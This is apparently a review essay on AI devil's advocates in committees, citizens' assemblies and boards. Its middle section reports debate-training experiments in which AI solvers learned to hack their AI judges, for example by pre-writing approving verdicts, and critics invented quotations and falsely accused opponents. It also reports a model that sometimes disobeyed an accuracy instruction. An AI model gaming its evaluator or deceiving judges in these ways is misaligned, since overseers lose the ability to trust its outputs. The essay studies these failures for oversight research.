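**Equal limits on length and speed.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in text chats about British policy. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. The AI changed people's attitudes by 4.1 points more than the debaters did, even after the debaters had trained against it. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it take about a minute and a half to respond, its advantage was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

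This is good evidence that limits on length and speed reduce an AI's persuasive advantage over people. The experiment changed both together, so either may have been responsible. It does not show that limits make verdicts more accurate, because the policy questions had no right answers and a limit also constrains an AI that is telling the truth. The result is most useful for an AI devil's advocate, which argues against people who type slowly, whereas two AI debaters can already write equally fast.

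When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. It did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. An AI devil's advocate with the same instruction might sometimes decline to oppose a correct majority, which would be welcome. But in oversight, people cannot assume that the AI will obey the instruction.

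The instruction did not remove the effect entirely, because the AI could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Verified quotations can mislead in the same way, and no experiment described here tested whether they protect human judges from manipulation.

Jones and colleagues had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people got feedback after each question, they accepted 67% of the accurate adviser's answers and 21% of the wrong one's. Without feedback, they accepted 38% and 48%, so they could not tell which adviser to trust. They had all read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, which suggests that a general warning is not enough.

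An organiser could use practice questions with known answers to give judges this feedback, but its effect is limited. In the first experiment, an adviser that had already been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of people on the last question, which was one they had felt very unsure about. A good record can also mislead judges. Of 24 people whose adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations and then argued for a falsehood, 23 accepted it. The practice questions should therefore include some on which the AI argues well for the wrong answer.

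### Safeguards that are still suggestions

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a checklist that would have judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. Attention to evidence may help judges find the answer without making them any harder to manipulate. Judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but most of those who cited physical evidence had read the two easier stories. In manipulated debates, the same group sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time.

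Looking for contradictions has slightly better support. Of eight judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in a manipulated debate, only two chose the manipulative side, compared with 63% of the others, though all eight had read the easiest story. In 72 conversations in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the AI's initial answer was wrong but the person gave the right answer afterwards. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out a contradiction, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. The method would fail against an AI that lies consistently, so a judge should not assume that a coherent case is true.

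An organiser could also directly test whether style influenced the judges by having someone rewrite both cases in plain language at equal length, then showing them to a second set of judges. If the two sets of judges reach clearly different verdicts, presentation probably decided one of them. Each debater should be allowed to check the rewrite of its own case before the new judges read it, to make sure the rewriter hasn't dropped evidence or repaired a weak argument.

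## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an AI system to argue. The original 2018 proposal would instead train debaters on judges' verdicts, so that winning tactics become more common. This training could teach a system to find real errors or to hack the judge. An AI dissenter trained to change minds may therefore behave quite differently from the prompted models in most human trials. The evidence on training comes from AI debates judged by AI models.

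### Rewards for a solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model attempts many problems, an AI judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this version of debate, one side proposes an answer and the other argues that it is wrong:

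1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

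The same model plays both roles and continues to train, while the judge stays fixed. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the problems. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, because debate is meant for tasks that have no key.

After training, only the solver's first answer is useful. In a shorter article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, provided that the solver becomes more accurate.

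### Why the solver gained reward and lost accuracy alone

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A solver that is right 70% of the time then earns an average reward of 0.72. If it finds a style of writing that gets 95% of its answers accepted, right or wrong, it earns 0.95 even if its accuracy drops to 60%. Training reinforces that style, and the solver then earns no more for right answers than for wrong ones.

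One such style was to write the judge's verdict in advance. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The right answer is 704, which includes cases where the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch and cases where it arrives after some of the other remaining letters have been typed. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. It added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic), and the judge accepted the answer.

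*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a more extreme case with much smaller models and school mathematics. During training, one solver's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the right answers for much longer, and the solver reached a higher peak:

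| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on verified answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training a lone solver.

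Some critiques worked as they should under the theory. In one debate, the solver claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic replied that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge ruled against the solver.

The comparison pools three training runs without a critic and four with one, and there was only one run with the answer key. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. But two other remedies, showing the judge two solutions to compare and making the solver write numbered steps, did worse than the lone solver.

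### The critic can hack the judge too

The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge mistook length for quality. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

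The critic's standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lowered its reward. It learned the same habits as a critic whose prompt told it to attack. Some of its objections pointed to steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

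The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. However, the solver's rebuttals also used capitals and accusations. A rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge.

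Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and emphasized the danger more. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not the solutions were correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic spoke last, it learned to agree at first and attack at the end.

Accuracy could still rise under such a judge. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the solver is rewarded four times as often for a right solution as for a wrong one. A critic that makes a judge too harsh can therefore do less damage to the solver than a trick that gets every answer accepted.

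Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues' model had already largely mastered its problems, so they limited its private reasoning to make the task harder. The DeepMind model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models, training methods and limits on the critic. The two sets of results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the DeepMind critic took over too when it had no word limit.

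### Does the critic need training?

An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the reading task with hidden stories. It assigned each debater an answer, so it measured whether the judge chose correctly, not whether a solver improved. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

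After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer and repeated themselves. A second AI judge that was not used in training also favoured the most successful debaters, but it agreed much less with the first judge about the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on the first judge in particular.

Debate's advantage over a lone consultant came mostly from letting judges hear both sides, and rebuttals added little. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with a lone consultant, 75% with double consultancy, which presents both sides without rebuttals, and 77% with debate.

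Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 whether the critic has to improve. Instead of training models, it generated many solutions and critiques for 28 questions and selected those that the judge scored most favourably. On coding questions, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate, and adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not learn was no better than none. Both findings may hold, because a fixed critic could be enough against a small amount of selection but fail against a solver that has had a long time to learn to get past it.

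### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic without any training can also help, but only with some judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges decided whether a stronger model's answer was right, and the critic was free to agree with the answer. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

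| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
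| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate beat open consultancy significantly in the first five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. But in the fifth row, a judge that saw only the answer did as well as one that read a debate, so debate won there only because the consultant's arguments had made the judge worse. Full debate beat the answer alone by more than 0.01 in only four of the eight rows.

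The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which covers the code and logic results, identifies two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three, so that advantage is not enough by itself. With only five pairings, the two conditions are a hypothesis that fits the data.

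Two programming examples show why checking matters. In the first, a program had to build a tree from n points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to s. The solver's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For three points the minimum is therefore 5, but the program would not reject a request for a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict to reject the program.

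In the second example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table that seemed to check this, but the table relied on a special rule that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a correct objection is of no use if the judge treats it as an opinion to summarise.

Even the better judges may have relied heavily on the critic's authority. On the coding task, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, though recall also differed partly because critics make more mistakes on hard questions.

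### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

Oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability widens. To measure by how much, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player whose rating is D points lower than the opponent's has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

or about 9% at a gap of 400 points. They gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill in four oversight games.

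At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success with debate, compared with 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation. These estimates already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time.

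Debate's lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks, because Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on an earlier DeepMind experiment in which the judge chose between two answers, so guessing would succeed half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and the DeepMind critic became misleading only through training.

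Wang questions whether the capability gap matters most. Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be due to chance. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the solver. Still, the result suggests that a developer should look for a more accurate judge as well as a smaller gap.

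### What transfers to human groups

Rewarding an AI devil's advocate for the number of votes it changes, or for members' ratings, would resemble training the lone solver, because the system would earn approval without facing an opponent or being checked against a correct answer. A developer could instead reward objections that later prove correct, at least for decisions whose outcomes become known.

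A critic trained through debate is also poorly suited to arguing the minority case. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate its bluffs because they discard it after training and keep the solver. A committee would hear the critic, and a quotation it invented could change a vote. An organiser should therefore ask how the developer trained a system, and should not assume that telling it to be honest will override that training.

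The results from Elasky and colleagues support asking an AI dissenter for one objection that members can check, and having someone check it before the discussion moves on. They are also a reason to test beforehand whether the AI is better than the members at spotting wrong answers on similar questions. If it isn't, its objections may add little, however well it argues.

The numbers do not transfer to human groups, partly because people may judge debates better than AI models do, as they did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. A training run also gives a system thousands of attempts against one unchanging judge. No single committee would provide that, although a product used by many committees might collect as much feedback. Finally, mathematics and code have answers that a judge can check, whereas many groups meet to decide subjective questions, where Kenton and colleagues expect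 persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise.

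## Use in citizens' assemblies, boards and other voting bodies

Some assemblies and boards already use AI to raise overlooked views or challenge plans, but there is no documented case of a real assembly or board voting after an AI argued against the majority. The closest examples are a student assembly in which AI suggested questions for experts, and an unnamed company where a director asks AI to argue against every acquisition. Other work consists of proposals and experiments with related tools.

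### Proposals for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public, often 100 to 150 people over several weekends, to learn about a political issue, discuss it and agree or vote on recommendations. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens' Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024, Journal of Deliberative Democracy) describes eleven possible uses of AI across this process, from summarising learning materials to translation. One, which McKinney did not test, is a devil's advocate that produces objections to an emerging consensus. Kelly McBride, one of four practitioners interviewed for the article, advised wording the objections as open-ended questions so that the AI does not push members in a particular direction.

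DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, published in July 2026, distinguishes "complementary" tools, which exercise people's skills, from "competitive" tools, which replace those skills and leave users less capable once the tool is gone. The abacus is complementary because people who train with it can still do arithmetic without it. By this standard, AI can usefully point out a perspective the group has overlooked, or a strong objection that an emerging consensus has not answered, because the members still have to work out a response. They lose that practice if AI weighs the arguments for them. DemocracyNext acknowledges that few tools have been tested against this standard, so its classification is mostly reasoned prediction.

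*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) summarises the DemocracyNext paper. McKinney took part in both projects, so they are not independent endorsements of an AI dissenter.

### What assemblies and online forums have tried

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a three-day assembly of 19 university students on campus sustainability. In one session, groups of four or five talked for half an hour. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people whose views were missing from the discussion, such as the owner of a small local business. It wrote what each would disagree with, and could also suggest a question for a panel of experts.

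Some groups adopted versions of these questions, including one about the cost to small businesses, but left out most of the others. Students found some questions too general or redundant. They said the tool prompted discussion of missing views, but the study had no comparison group.

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform had over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that its software can privately prompt quiet participants to speak and suggest an argument that their group has barely discussed, taken from a list that people vetted beforehand. The platform encourages human dissent without arguing a case of its own, and its deliberative polls end with individual surveys, not a group decision.

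Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a more direct approach in two randomised experiments with 4,397 people in the UK. Small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. A bot interrupted after two, five and eight minutes, each time with an argument nobody had mentioned.

In the second experiment, groups voiced an average of 16.6 different arguments when the bot was labelled an AI moderator, compared with 15.4 without a bot. The whole increase could have come from members repeating the bot's three arguments. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments. But participants rated the discussion as less representative when an AI moderator was present, and thought members had less opportunity to contribute. The groups did not vote.

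### What company boards do

Birchall (2026), in the November Fortune article *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards are using AI to challenge management, often without a formal policy. Besides the director who has AI oppose every deal, the article describes a chief executive who has it play an activist investor. It doesn't name either company or describe a particular vote.

When a director uses AI privately in this way, the other directors may be unable to examine what influenced their colleague. In an Australian case about the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers. But according to *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026), it criticised private reliance on AI summaries "unregulated by any agreed policy". The judgment concerned summaries, but the same worry applies when a director privately asks AI for the case against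 a deal.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 by appointing an AI called SKAI to its board as a voting member. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, while the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law. An AI dissenter does not need a vote, because its job is to argue against the majority before the members vote.

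### Who writes the AI's instructions

Whoever writes an AI's instructions can influence which objections a group hears. A chief executive who asks AI to play an activist investor, for example, is choosing which critic to face. Assembly organisers have similar power. McKinney notes that the framing of the Global Assembly, an international climate assembly, may have steered members towards limiting climate change and away from adapting to it. Language models can also have political leanings.

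Organisers can vet a list of arguments to reduce the risk of inaccurate or slanted objections, but then the people who compile the list decide what counts as reasonable. Vuk and colleagues built their list from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. It contained no fringe opinions, and they suggest this may have made people with such views feel less represented.

A fairer arrangement is to give the AI a general rule, such as "raise the strongest unanswered objection to whichever option is leading", and have members approve it before discussion starts. On a board, the managers whose proposal is under review should not write the AI's instructions.

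### Whether an unelected voice may sway a vote

Assemblies already listen to experts and campaigners whom nobody elected, so being unelected does not by itself disqualify an AI. Unlike an AI, though, a human witness can be held responsible for what they say. One AI system could also give the same slanted argument to every small group in an assembly, whereas different human facilitators would probably not all make the same mistake.

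McBride asked of AI-written consensus statements, "at what point does the AI become a participant?" McKinney answers that members must be able to question whatever the AI produces and must control the outcome. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages would also help, since such limits removed AI's persuasive advantage over people in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Having the AI word its objections as questions is weaker protection. In the healthcare experiments, the bot asked, "Have you considered reliability?" but then asserted that AI could perform more reliably than people.

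AI may also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, randomly assigning each task to AI or humans. People were slightly less interested in taking part when AI did the task (by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations), and the difference was concentrated among people sceptical of AI. An assembly that announces an AI dissenter might therefore lose some of those people before it begins. However, the survey described hypothetical events, and none of its twelve tasks was to argue against a majority.

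### False balance when the majority is well founded

Suppose 90 members of a 100-member assembly support a recommendation for good reasons. If an AI gets as much time to oppose it as they get to defend it, the evidence may look evenly divided. Stanford's prompts could cause a milder version of this problem, since a group may have neglected an argument because it was weak. Even AI mediation that seeks common ground can give minority views more than their proportional weight. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that one such system did so after participants had criticised its drafts.

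Routine opposition also does more harm when the majority is usually right. Suppose, using invented rates, that challenges correct 30% of wrong majorities and overturn 5% of right ones. If the majority is right in 70 of 100 decisions, the challenges correct nine decisions and spoil three or four. If it is right in 90, they correct three and spoil four or five. A body with a good record should therefore be wary of an AI that opposes every majority.

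DemocracyNext's narrower proposal avoids some of this, because the AI would speak only when the group had left a strong objection unanswered. The AI should also be free to report that it has found none. It may still misjudge how strong an objection is, so supporters of the majority view need time to reply.

### Whether members stop objecting

The head of Diligent, which sells software to boards, told Fortune that AI lets directors avoid "awkward" arguments because none of them has to play devil's advocate. But directors who never have those arguments may get worse at them. DemocracyNext cites an experiment in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks performed worse once they lost access to it.

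That experiment was not about dissent. In the healthcare discussions, people voiced slightly more arguments with the bot than without it, but each group met only once, which is too little time for habits to change. A board could test for the problem by holding some meetings without its AI dissenter and counting the objections that directors raise. Asking directors for their objections before the AI speaks would give them a reason to keep preparing their own.

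### Speaking for people who are absent

One member of the student assembly warned that AI personas could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy did not ask real business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them, and they note that language models are less accurate at predicting the opinions of minority groups. An inaccurate persona could make members think less of the people it is meant to help.

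Members of the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion heard from people whose lives the law had affected. DemocracyNext doubts that AI-generated testimony could have had the same effect.

An AI can point out a gap without pretending to be anyone. For example, it could note that nobody has discussed the cost to small shops, and the organisers could then invite a shopkeeper. Some students found that the personas' life stories made abstract concerns more real, but recorded testimony from real people could do that too. The AI could also present a real view by relaying a member's private objection, though this made junior members feel less safe in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

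### Questions of fact and questions of value

An assembly's decision, like a board's choice of supplier, can mix questions of fact and value. If the assembly is deciding whether to close a shopping street to cars, an AI dissenter might point to overlooked journey times that show whether the closure would delay ambulances. But weighing a quieter street against easier access for drivers is a question of value, so the dissenter may have no error to expose, and a change in the vote would not show that the decision had improved.

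On questions of value, a reasonable aim is a fair hearing, in which the losing side can see that others considered its reasons. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness to accept a decision as legitimate after losing.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers on policy questions such as whether employers should favour domestic workers. An AI interviewer had recorded people talking about their experiences and beliefs. Some participants explored an interactive map of these people's views and listened to extracts from the interviews. All participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the map rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. They were not consistently more willing to engage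 with people who disagreed.

The AI collected and organised real people's experiences, so the experiment supports using AI to help members hear each other's reasons. It provides little evidence about moral arguments that an AI composes itself. Participants also had little at stake, unlike residents who lose a vote about their own street.

### A model brief for an AI dissenter

The following brief is an illustration built from these sources. No assembly has tested it, and the numbers are only starting points.

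| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Once members have a draft recommendation and have raised their own objections, the AI presents the strongest objection they have not answered. It labels the objection as one of fact or of value. For facts, it cites the assembly's evidence. For values, it points to testimony from people who hold that view. If it finds no strong objection, it reports that. It does not vote or speak as a person or group. A panel of members, including opponents of the leading option, approves these instructions in advance. |
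| Disclosure | The chair tells members that an AI wrote the objection, which company made the model, who operates it and that its instructions tell it to look for objections. |
| Time limit | The AI makes one statement of up to 150 words, which takes about a minute to read aloud. It may answer members' questions in up to 50 words each. |
| Right of reply | Members have at least ten minutes to question the statement, ask staff to check it and respond. A member speaks last, and everyone then votes privately. |
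| Published transcript | The organisers publish the instructions, the AI's statements, members' replies without their names, any corrections and the result of the vote. |

A board could use most of these terms, but it would usually need to keep the transcript with its confidential minutes. It should also adopt the brief as a written policy and give the AI's objection to every director, so that nobody relies on it privately.

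## Testing whether the AI dissenter improves decisions

An organisation that adopts a brief like this one still needs to test whether the AI's objections improve its decisions. An objection can change a group's decision for better or worse, so the test has to count both kinds of change and compare them with what groups do when no AI objects.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the emerging majority is right, a the correction rate and b the overturning rate. Before the challenge, the group's accuracy is p. Afterwards, the group is right if it started right and kept its answer, which has probability p(1 − b), or if it started wrong and switched to the right answer, which has probability (1 − p)a. Subtracting p from the sum of these gives the change in accuracy:

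(1 − p)a − pb.

Suppose that challenges correct 30% of wrong majorities and overturn 10% of right ones. In 100 decisions, the results would be:

| How often the majority is right | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 5 | +10 points |
| 70% | 9 | 7 | +2 points |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | −6 points |

The break-even point is p = a/(a + b), which is 75% here. For a group that is right nine times in ten, the dissenter would help only if the correction rate were more than nine times the overturning rate. An AI dissenter is therefore suited to groups that are often wrong, as they are when each member holds different facts. An organisation has to measure both rates to know whether its groups are wrong often enough. With the rates that Carro and colleagues found for individual judges after a debate (35% for correction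 and 16% for overturning), the break-even point would be about 69%.

Researchers use the same arithmetic to study how AI models revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits a model's accuracy after revision into right answers kept and wrong answers fixed. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models that reviewed their own answers to materials science questions improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had more errors to fix and fewer right answers to spoil. The models worked alone, so these numbers do not apply to committees.

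Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, add a term for a system that asks for a revision only when it has reason to doubt the answer. For a dissenter that does not challenge every majority, the change in accuracy becomes

(1 − p)·w·a − p·r·b,

where w is the share of wrong majorities that the AI challenges and r is the share of right ones. If p is 90%, a is 30% and b is 10%, challenging every majority costs six points. An AI that challenged 60% of wrong majorities and 15% of right ones would gain about half a point. Good judgement about when to object can matter as much as good objections.

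Groups also change their minds without any AI, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those changes from the AI's effect. Suppose ordinary discussion corrects 20% of wrong majorities and overturns 5% of right ones. At p = 70%, that raises accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with two points with the AI in the table. The dissenter would therefore seem helpful in a before-and-after comparison, even though accuracy would be half a point lower than in a control group without it.

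### What to record

Members should vote privately before the discussion, again just before the AI speaks, and once more at the end. The second vote shows what the majority believed when the AI challenged it. Groups without an AI should vote at the same points, because being asked to vote again may itself make people reconsider.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI advice, describes a method that uses a person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision to separate people who rightly switched from people who should have kept their answer. With only two options, a dissenter is right exactly when the majority is wrong, so the correction and overturning rates capture the same distinction. With three or more, the AI may oppose a wrong majority by arguing for another wrong option, so the record should state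 which option the AI defended.

Experiments should score groups without a majority separately from groups that chose wrongly. Scoring split groups as wrong, as the hiring experiment did, can make an AI that only encourages agreement appear to correct errors. Chen and colleagues show how a similar scoring rule can make models appear to improve. When software could not read a model's first answer, that answer counted as wrong, so a model that only wrote its second answer more legibly seemed to have corrected itself. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, such effects were larger than those of real changes of answer.

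Four other records help to explain a change in the vote:

- **Who changed sides, and in which direction.** A steady majority can hide one member who gave up the right answer and another who adopted it.
- **Confidence at each vote.** Members may keep their votes but become less sure of them. In the debate experiment, judges who started with low confidence improved by about four points more than the others, although the difference could be chance.
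- **New facts.** Someone who does not know which groups had the AI should list each relevant fact and who first mentioned it.
- **The outcome, if it becomes known.** Members should agree before the vote on what would count as a good result and when they will check.

Outcomes are less informative than they seem, because an organisation usually sees only the results of what it chose. If an AI's objection stops a board from making an acquisition, the board may never learn whether it would have been a good one. Cases with known answers are the only reliable way to measure how often the AI's objections stop good decisions and how often they stop bad ones.

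### Why satisfaction and the amount of discussion mislead

Groups can differ greatly in accuracy even when their members rate their discussions similarly. Córdova and colleagues asked participants in their hiring experiment how well members had pooled information and weighed the options. The answers did not differ significantly between groups with and without AI, even though groups with AI chose the right candidate far more often.

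In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups chose a city to host a sporting event. Only about a quarter chose the best city, but participants rated their success highly regardless of what help their group had received.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the Google DeepMind research on dividing money among charities, found that people preferred discussions with an AI facilitator even though it did not significantly increase agreement. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among members than before. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI shifted where the money went.

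Word and message counts are also poor measures of whether the AI improves decisions. When an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, the average chat grew from 134 to 315 words, but the AI wrote all of the extra text and people wrote slightly less. In both the hiring and the city experiments, groups with and without AI sent similar numbers of messages. An organisation should still ask members about their experience, since people may refuse to use a tool they dislike. It should report their answers separately from accuracy.

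### How many groups a test needs

The group is the unit to count, because members who have talked to each other do not give independent answers. To compare two conditions, a standard approximation for the number of groups in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are now the success rates without and with the AI. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. That chance is called the test's power.

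The hiring experiment provides realistic inputs. Success rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, so the numerator is about 7.85 × (0.220 + 0.246), or 3.65. Dividing by 0.239² gives 64 groups per condition. The experiment had 46, which gives about 66% power for an effect of that size. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, so a follow-up should plan for a smaller one:

| Success rate with the AI, starting from 32.6% | Groups needed per condition |
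|---|---|
| 56.5% | 64 |
| 44.6% | 255 |
| 37.6% | 1,427 |

These figures count only groups that finish. If one person leaves a group of three, the researchers usually have to exclude the other two as well. Córdova and colleagues could use 138 of 186 groups, and at that rate a team would have to recruit 87 groups to end up with 64. The larger charity study was designed to detect a small effect, a standardised difference of 0.19, which required 264 groups by the study's own formula. The researchers recruited enough people for 265 groups, but only 225 completed the task.

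The overturning rate is harder to measure than overall accuracy because it may be low and only groups that start out right can be used to measure it. If none of 60 right majorities changes its answer, the true overturning rate could still be about 5%. For a body that is right 90% of the time, an overturning rate of even 3.3% would cancel out a correction rate of 30%. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 90 right majorities, with none overturned. A small trial that finds "no significant increase" in overturned decisions therefore doesn't show that the AI is safe to use.

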